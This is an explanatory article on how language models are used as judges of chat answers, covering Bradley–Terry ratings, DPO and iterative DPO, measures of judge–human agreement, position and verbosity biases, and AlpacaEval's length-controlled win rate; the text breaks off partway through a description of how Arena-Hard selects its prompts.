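# Language models that judge their own outputs: Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding training, and how well model judges match human preferences

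## How chat models are compared and trained on preferences

A chat model is a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text) that developers have trained further to answer people's requests. Developers also use chat models to grade answers, and a model used this way is called an "LLM-as-a-judge", or judge. The model that writes the answers is called the actor, and one model can do both.

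Model judges' grades are mainly used to rank chat models on benchmarks and to supply the reward when developers train a model on its own outputs. In Self-Rewarding training, a model grades its own answers and learns from the grades. Meta-Rewarding training also has the model grade its own grading. Both uses rely on the grades reflecting what people prefer, so it helps to know first how researchers collect those preferences and train models on them.

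### Votes in place of an answer key

Open-ended requests have no answer key, unlike multiple-choice questions. For example, one of the 80 questions in a test set called MT-Bench is a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and good posts can differ in almost every word. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that a rule-based program can hardly mark such answers, and that older metrics, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, fail on them too. Most requests are open-ended. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Classification and question answering, where a key might work, made up about 18%.

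Researchers therefore show people two answers and ask which is better. The best-known place for this is Chatbot Arena, a public website. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it grew out of a multi-university group called LMSYS in 2023 and later became a separate project. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they could not hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard. The site is now called Arena, and by 22 November 2026 its text leaderboard covered 427 models and drew on 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

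Later evidence supports the use of comparisons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models whose versions never changed. As people's standards rose, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models grew by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. But in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

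Human votes are noisy. The contractors who labelled data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a second group that had produced no training data reached 77%. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge a sample of Arena battles, checking facts with a search engine. The students agreed with each other on 79% to 90% of battles and with the original voters on 73% to 83%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between those ranges to voters who overlooked factual errors, and most of the disagreement among the students to prompts with no single right answer. A model judge that agrees with people 80% of the time may therefore do about as well as another person would.

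### From votes to ratings

To turn a pile of pairwise votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each model a score $s$ and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A model that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting the statistical model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter.

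Arena's *FAQ* compares the result to the Elo ratings of chess players. In November 2026 the top model on the text leaderboard had a rating of 1,527, seven points above the second. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so with a seven-point lead the top model would win about 51% of decisive votes against the second.

### Training on demonstrations and preferences

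The standard methods of training chat models use the same formula. In the work that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set out the training procedure that many later projects follow.

Preference training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to reproduce them word by word. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. They then trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs (nine answers yield 36). Training adjusts the reward model so that the difference between its scores for two answers predicts, through the Bradley–Terry formula, which one the labeler preferred. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose rankings they had trained on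 72.4% of the time, and those of new labelers 69.6% of the time.

In the last stage, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

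Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal: maximise the reward $r$, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Mathematicians already knew the form of the best possible model $\pi^*$ for that goal. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

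$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that contains only the model's own probabilities:

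$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log h(y_w) - \log h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is the prompt, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and the rejected answer, which together form a preference pair.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually the fine-tuned model from which training started.
- $h(y)$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much likelier an answer has become since the start.
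- $\beta$ sets the strength of the tie to the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns the difference into a probability that the chosen answer wins.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the preference pairs, and $-\log$ makes the loss large when that probability is small.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, both ratios equal one, the predicted probability is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted probability rises to 53% and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on its parameter updates.

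DPO computes the loss for a pair the same way whether the label came from a careful expert, an inattentive voter or another model.

### Iterative DPO: generate, score, pair, train, repeat

Plain DPO works through a fixed set of pairs, which another model or an older version of the same one often wrote. As training goes on, the model's own answers look less and less like them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names this as the method's main limitation. Iterative DPO deals with it by making fresh pairs. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, proposed the version that matters most here. After a first round of DPO on human preferences, it runs as follows:

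1. Generate: the current model writes four answers to each new prompt.
2. Score: a reward model gives each answer a number.
3. Pair: the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, and the other two drop out.
4. Train: DPO runs on the new pairs together with the original human ones.
5. Repeat with the improved model.

Xu and colleagues restarted each round from the fine-tuned model. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain the internal features of neural networks, instead uses the round-one model as the reference for round two, so the model can drift further from where it began. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that every round needs new answers and new labels, so either approach takes more resources than a single round.

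The second round helped. Xu and colleagues compared the model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci-003, on 805 prompts, using a language model as the judge. The win rate, the share of prompts on which the model's answer was judged better, rose from 50.2% after one round to 53.6% after two.

In that experiment, a reward model trained on human preferences produced the scores in step 2. If the actor scores its own outputs instead, iterative DPO becomes a self-judging loop with no new human preferences added after the start.

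### Three ways to prompt a judge

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three judging formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a prompt and two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. This format is the closest match to an Arena vote, but the number of judgments needed to compare every pair of models grows quickly, from 45 per prompt with ten models to 1,225 with fifty.

In single-answer scoring, the judge model scores one answer at a time, for example out of ten. This takes only one judgment per answer, which is convenient for a training loop that has to pick the best of several. But two answers of slightly different quality may get the same score, and scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when someone changes the judge model.

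The third format adds a reference answer to the prompt, which suits mathematics and other questions with a checkable result. Zheng and colleagues tried it with GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved the problem separately and was then given its own solution as the reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve problems that it graded wrongly, apparently because the answers it was judging misled it.

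### Measuring a judge against people

The simplest measure of a judge is agreement, the share of comparisons on which the judge and a person pick the same answer. It depends heavily on the treatment of ties. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 about each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and counted a changed verdict as a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of MT-Bench comparisons, against 33% for random guessing among three outcomes. Excluding ties raised agreement to 85%, against 50% for guessing, but removed more than a third of the comparisons, many of them presumably close.

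Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. With the guessing rates above as $p_e$, the two results give a kappa of about 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without. Strictly, Cohen's version calculates $p_e$ from how often each rater gives each verdict. This matters when one model wins most of the time, because two raters who always pick that model will agree without reading the answers.

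Spearman's rank correlation ignores single verdicts and compares two rankings. For $n$ models without tied ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With three models, swapping the top two already brings it down to 0.5.

These measures can give completely different results. Suppose people and a judge each rank the answers of three models, A, B and C, on ten prompts. That gives three pairwise comparisons per prompt and 30 in all.

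| Prompts | People's order | Judge's order | Matching comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | A, B, C | A, B, C | 15 of 15 |
| 6–7 | A, B, C | C, B, A | 0 of 6 |
| 8–9 | C, B, A | A, B, C | 0 of 6 |
| 10 | C, B, A | C, B, A | 3 of 3 |

In an example with three models and ten prompts, people rank the models A, B, C on seven prompts and C, B, A on three. The judge also reverses the order on three prompts, but only one of those is a prompt where people reversed it too. Both give A a win rate of 70%, B 50% and C 30%, so Spearman's correlation is 1. But they agree on only 18 of the 30 pairwise comparisons, or 60%. Two raters who each favoured the higher-ranked model 70% of the time, without looking at the answers, would agree 58% of the time, so kappa is about 0.05.

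Real data can look much like this. In the battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker Llama-2-13b that Chiang and colleagues rechecked, Arena voters gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81.2% and a GPT-4 judge gave it 78.8%. The voters and the judge agreed on 75.6% of battles. If every vote is treated as a choice between two answers, chance would produce about 68% agreement, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.24. The same calculation gives a kappa of around zero for the voters and one of the human experts, so the judge's low kappa comes more from the uneven match-up than from a fault particular to the judge.

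The toy judge is as good as the people for ranking models on a leaderboard, because its mistakes cancel out. But it is poor for training, because DPO would receive the pair with the chosen and rejected answers swapped on four prompts in ten.

### Four views of the judge

Some researchers think a strong judge model can replace human raters. Others think a model can improve by training on its own judgments, though some of them add that its judging must be trained too. More cautious researchers think the judge must learn from labels it did not produce, such as verified answers to maths problems. The most sceptical think human labels are still necessary.

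The disputes over benchmarks and training are hard to separate because most of the evidence that models can improve by training on their own judgments consists of win rates assigned by model judges. If the judges used in training and in the benchmark both overrate long answers, for example, training can teach the model to write longer answers, and the benchmark will count this as an improvement.

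## The view that a model judge can replace human raters

The best-known argument for replacing human raters with a model comes from Zheng and colleagues, who built MT-Bench partly to test it. They regarded human evaluation as the gold standard, but too slow and expensive to use at scale. They argued that a strong model is a good substitute because it is cheap and fast, explains its verdicts, and agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. They had some reason to expect this agreement, since developers train chat models on human preferences and the models should have learned much of what people like.

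A model judge costs much less than a human rater. Zheng and colleagues paid raters 20 dollars to judge 20 questions, which took a little over half an hour. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists the April 2026 prices of 21 judge models, ranging from 15 cents to 5 dollars per million input tokens (words or pieces of words). If a comparison takes 2,000 tokens and the judge reads it twice, the most expensive model costs about two cents, compared with a dollar for a person.

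The claim about agreement needs more evidence.

### The MT-Bench experiment

MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. After writing a travel post about Hawaii, for example, the model must rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

Six models answered all 80 questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They differed widely in ability, and LLaMA-13B had not been trained to follow instructions.

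The 58 human raters were mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. Zheng and colleagues count them as experts because they are more skilled than typical crowd workers. Each rater compared anonymous pairs of answers to at least 20 questions, voting once on the first turn and once on the follow-up. They could skip up to five questions, and for some maths and reasoning questions they could see a reference solution. They cast about 3,000 votes in total. The model judges rated every pair, with almost the same instructions as the human raters.

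When judging the follow-ups, GPT-4 sometimes confused one assistant's earlier answer with the other's if the researchers put the two turns into separate prompts. Showing GPT-4 both conversations in full mostly solved this.

MT-Bench is small and the researchers wrote its questions themselves, so they also drew a random sample of 3,000 votes from the first 30,000 on Chatbot Arena, where visitors had asked whatever they liked.

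### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

The table shows the agreement Zheng and colleagues found. As before, a GPT-4 verdict that changed with the order of the answers counts as a tie.

| Votes | Raters compared | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | Two people | 63% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up | GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
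| MT-Bench, follow-up | Two people | 67% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 and the voter | 64% | 87% |

These numbers are the main evidence for model judges. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, however one treats ties. The Arena figures are similar, but that sample has only one vote per battle, so it can't show how often people agreed with each other.

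The 85% and 81% are not enough to conclude that GPT-4 was better than a person. The human figure is based on only 479 pairs of votes, so the four-point gap could be chance. The comparison also favours any judge that picks the popular answer. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A matches two of the three people.

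They therefore also compared GPT-4 and individual raters with the majority vote on each question. On first turns, with ties included, GPT-4 matched the majority 67% of the time and individual raters 81%. Without ties, the figures were 85% and 90%. This comparison errs in the other direction, favoring the human raters, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. A fairer method is to compare each person with the pooled verdict of the other raters. He, Shan and colleagues did this in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) for three software-engineering tasks, such as rating summaries of code. They found that the best judges from the original studies fell below the human baseline. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges did not consistently improve the results.

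Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better than they are. On the Arena votes without ties, GPT-3.5 reached 83% agreement and Claude-v1 84%, not far below GPT-4's 87%. With ties included, their agreement fell to 54% and 53%, and GPT-4's to 64%. A judge that often changes its verdict when the answers are swapped gets many ties, so dropping ties removes those unreliable verdicts. Agreement also depends on which models are compared, since judges and people agree much more often when one answer comes from a far better model.

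When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues also showed the rater GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said yes in 75% of cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. Some of the disagreements counted against GPT-4 therefore involve votes that the rater would not have defended. But raters saw an argument only when it went against their choice, and no control group read equally fluent arguments for the opposite verdict. There is therefore no way to separate the effect of GPT-4's good judgment from that of its persuasiveness.

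A model smaller than GPT-4 can also serve as a judge. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, was at first nearly useless as a judge and often failed to give its verdict in a form that a program could read. After the researchers trained it on 20,000 Arena votes, it agreed with voters on 85.5% of the test votes when ties were excluded and 56.8% when they were included.

### Position bias

Zheng and colleagues tested their judges for several weaknesses, including position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

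To measure position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1 was partly reacting to the label "Assistant A", since its consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants. The standard prompt told the judges to avoid position bias, but GPT-4 did nearly as well (62.5%) with a shorter prompt that left out this warning.

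One example casts doubt on the value of a model judge's explanations. GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It called the first one more detailed and pointed to its advice on dress and language. It called the other answer more detailed when the order was reversed, and pointed to its advice on forms of address and eye contact. Each explanation is plausible, so a developer who read only one would have no reason to suspect that the order had decided the result.

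The test is deliberately hard, since even people can't always choose between such similar answers. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time. Consistency also varied by type of question, at 86% for maths and coding but 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. Writing and humanities questions usually have no answer key, and a judge is most useful there.

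The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and count inconsistent verdicts as ties. This doubles the number of judge calls. Choosing the order at random for each comparison requires only one call. Individual verdicts may still be wrong, but over many comparisons neither model gains from its position. That is good enough for a leaderboard, but less so for training.

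Zheng and colleagues also added three examples of good judgments to the prompt. This raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but it made each call four times as expensive and left the model's agreement with people about the same.

### Padding and style

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding any information. They inserted the reworded list before the original, so a list of five items became ten items that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

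Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). In one case GPT-3.5 called the padded answer "more detailed and accurate", although it differed only in explaining two steps in molecular biology twice. The standard prompt tells judges to ignore length, but this apparently did little for the two weaker models.

Zheng and colleagues had no remedy for padding other than a stronger judge, though benchmark designers later began to correct scores for length. The test Zheng and colleagues used catches only obvious repetition, so a judge could pass it and still overrate answers that add true but unnecessary material.

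A separate experiment suggests how much style can affect a judge's scores. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on 3,000 selected conversations with ChatGPT, and its average mark from GPT-4 on MT-Bench rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten. Training on the full collection, which was more than 70 times as large, gave almost the same mark, 6.00. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the small set raised the score only from 35.2 to 37.3, while the full collection raised it to 47.1. The small set had mostly taught the model to answer in a way that GPT-4 rated highly. People may well prefer such answers too, so the high marks were not necessarily errors. But they are weak evidence of knowledge, and Zheng and colleagues recommended using both model judges and tests like MMLU.

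### Maths grading

One of the maths problems that GPT-4 could solve but graded wrongly was to find the total cost of five novels at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 and two philosophy books at 45. When asked directly, GPT-4 gave the correct total of 280 dollars. As a judge comparing answers of 115 and 295 dollars, it correctly calculated the subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and judged that answer correct.

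Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem step by step before comparing the answers cut its failures in the maths test from 14 of 20 to 6. But the answers were still in the prompt, and GPT-4 sometimes copied their mistakes into its own working. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate prompt, then giving it that solution as a reference for judging, which left 3 failures.

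The test covered only ten questions, so the exact rates are uncertain. The remedy also depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. If its own solution is wrong, using that solution as the reference will steer it towards the wrong verdict.

### Favouring its own answers

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own answers by comparing the win rates each judge gave the six models with those from human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

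The researchers left the question open because they had little data and the differences were small. A controlled test would require rewriting one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which they saw no easy way to do. Without such a test, the high marks a judge gives its own answers could reflect bias or real strengths that the human raters missed. Later studies have tried to separate these explanations.

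### Current judges on the same votes

GPT-4's scores from 2023 are now outdated. Norman and colleagues repeated the MT-Bench comparison with 21 newer judges, using 2,391 of the original expert comparisons. They also ran the judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labeled for objective correctness instead of preference. The table gives results for six of the judges. Position bias is the distance, in percentage points, between 50% and the share of wins that went to answers in one position.

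| Judge | Agreement with people, MT-Bench | Agreement with correct label, JudgeBench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 19.2 |

Model judges agree with people about as often as they did in 2023. The figures are not exactly comparable, because Norman and colleagues left out only the ties called by human raters, while the 2023 figure also leaves out GPT-4's ties. Still, the judges match the MT-Bench votes about equally well, even though their JudgeBench results show that they differ greatly in ability. The most likely explanation is that disagreement among the human raters limits how well any judge can match their votes. If two experts agree 81% of the time, even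 an excellent judge can't match the votes much more than 85% of the time. This supports the case for replacing human raters, but it also means that MT-Bench can no longer show which of the strong judges is best.

Norman and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from Cohen's kappa, which ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 21 judges. They attribute the gap between these values and the 85% to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. GPT-4's 2023 results give a kappa of about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them, so the newer kappa values very probably include the ties that the 85% leaves out. By this measure too, newer judges are no closer to the human votes than GPT-4 was.

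Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, kept the ties and used the 761 MT-Bench comparisons with at least two human votes. Qwen3-32B, an open model, matched the human majority on 71.9% of them, GPT-4 on 67.1% and individual people on 82.7%. The human figure is probably inflated here too, because people's own votes counted toward the majority. In three runs with the same prompt and settings, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times for only 61.3% of comparisons.

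Stronger judges still show the weaknesses found in 2023, but to a lesser degree. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Padding answers with an empty, harmless passage produced a verbosity bias of about 0.13 in the MiniMax judges, compared with 0.547 in the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B. Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in any of their judges, but they measured the correlation between length and verdict on ordinary answers, not the judges' reaction to padding. They also used a single prompt and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so their results may not hold for judges in normal use.

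Asking a model judge several times does not replace a panel of people, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. When Yang and colleagues took the majority of five votes from Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Current judges on new votes

The MT-Bench votes compare models that are now very old, so newer human data is a useful check. Yang and colleagues tested eight main judges and two reference models on several sets of human labels. On 1,997 Chatbot Arena pairs, the best judge agreed with the voter 74.2% of the time. GPT-4's 87% is much higher, but it excludes every battle where GPT-4's verdict changed. The 74.2% is also at the low end of the 73% to 83% agreement that Chiang and colleagues found between Arena voters and graduate students who re-judged their battles.

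How model judges compare with people depends on the task. On PandaLM, a collection of pairwise judgments, Yang and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.753 for the best model judge and 0.920 for people. On 200 graded answers to technical questions, the kappa was 0.620 for the best model judge and 0.562 for people.

A model judge can predict the majority choice well even when people barely agree with each other. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, asked 288 online participants which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Two participants agreed 56.0% of the time, little better than chance, but GPT-5-mini matched the majority 72.0% of the time. Those two figures are not directly comparable, as the A, A, B example shows, so the researchers also left out one participant at a time and compared that person and the judge with everyone else.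 They estimated an 84.1% probability that the judge would match the remaining participants at least as well as the person did. This is strong support for replacing an individual rater, though it covers only one judge and one topic.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar result for more specialised work. It compares a GPT-5.5 judge with human experts on ten pairs of AI-written research reports, each seen by five experts. The judge matched individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts matched each other, and agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. With only 50 human judgments, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%.

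Agreement was also lower than on MT-Bench when judges assessed long reports. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submitted their own data and chose between two complete analyses, with reports that averaged 13 pages. On 500 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Only one user voted on each pair, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed with that user, or whether these judges are worse than a human substitute would be.

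## The view that judge-scored benchmarks reproduce human rankings

Some researchers make the more modest claim that a model judge may get many single verdicts wrong but still rank models in nearly the same order as people do, because its errors largely cancel over hundreds of prompts. That would be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better. The claim also matters for self-judging loops, because researchers often measure the loops' progress with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks scored by a model judge.

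Averages are steadier than single verdicts. On MT-Bench, Qwen3-32B often changed its verdict when it judged the same pair again. In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo grade one model's answers to 500 prompts three times, and the overall scores were 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75 out of 100. The judges differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. Averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, so adding more prompts won't help if a judge overrates long answers on every prompt.

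### AlpacaEval and answer length

AlpacaEval had this problem. Its 805 prompts resemble what users typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early open chat model. As *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains, the model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every prompt. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo reads the two answers in random order and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. Because every model is compared with the same baseline, adding a new one takes only 805 comparisons, however many models are already on the leaderboard.

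AlpacaEval's designers did not correct for length at first, because people in their data also preferred longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to exploit that preference. Dubois and colleagues showed how easy this was by adding one sentence to the prompts, without changing the model. When they told the baseline model to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%.

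### Deriving the length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. They estimated it with logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a sum of terms. The result is the Bradley–Terry formula with two extra terms. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$,

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

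- $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.
- $\Delta_x$ is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences.
- $\tanh$ is a curve that flattens out, so each further increase in length counts for less.
- $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice between these two models.
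- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how much that difficulty changes the tested model's chances.

The instruction term accounts for differences in models' strengths. For instance, a baseline that is unusually good at coding will win more often on coding prompts, regardless of response length.

Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulty of each prompt from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a model would not change the scores of the others.

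To get the length-controlled win rate, they set $\Delta_x$ to zero. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the length term disappears, and what remains is an average over the prompts:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.5, but writes longer answers, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1. Its answer is longer by one standard deviation on prompt 1 and by two standard deviations on prompt 2.

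| | Model term | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win | With length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.3 | 64% | 45% |
| Prompt 2 | −0.5 | 0.96 | −0.3 | 54% | 31% |
| Average | | | | 59% | 38% |

According to the regression, the model's apparent lead over the baseline comes from length. Doubling the extra length on prompt 2 raised the length term by only 0.2 because the curve flattens.

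A developer could exploit the correction by cutting almost every answer to a few characters and leaving only the best ones whole. The regression would attribute the losses to shortness and predict a much better result at equal length. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2% and barely affected unmanipulated entries.

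### What the correction achieved

For the same three styles of answer, the table gives each model's win rate before and after length control.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% → 21.6% | 15.8% → 30.2% | 23.2% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
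| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

Asking the baseline for detail now raises its score by less than two points, but asking for brevity still lowers it by eight. The short answers may have left out something useful, or the correction may be incomplete.

The leaderboard changed considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. An open Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were over a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell eight. Most of the models that fell furthest were open and had gone through preference training. Dubois and colleagues think these models' developers may have exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. If so, such a benchmark may be an unreliable measure of preference training.

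Length control also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Over the 38 models on both leaderboards, Spearman's correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the improvement could be due to chance. The experiment with concise and detailed answers is better evidence that the correction works.

Length control treats length as a distraction, but some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needed. The regression doesn't separate this useful detail from padding. It estimates which answer would be preferred if both were equally long, and a user comparing the actual answers may reasonably prefer the longer one.

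### How Arena-Hard chooses and scores its prompts

Easy prompts can also spoil a ranking. If every good model answers them well, a judge has little to choose between. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, therefore built Arena-Hard from the most demanding requests that people had made on Chatbot Arena:

1. They took 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English.
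2. A clustering program sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics.
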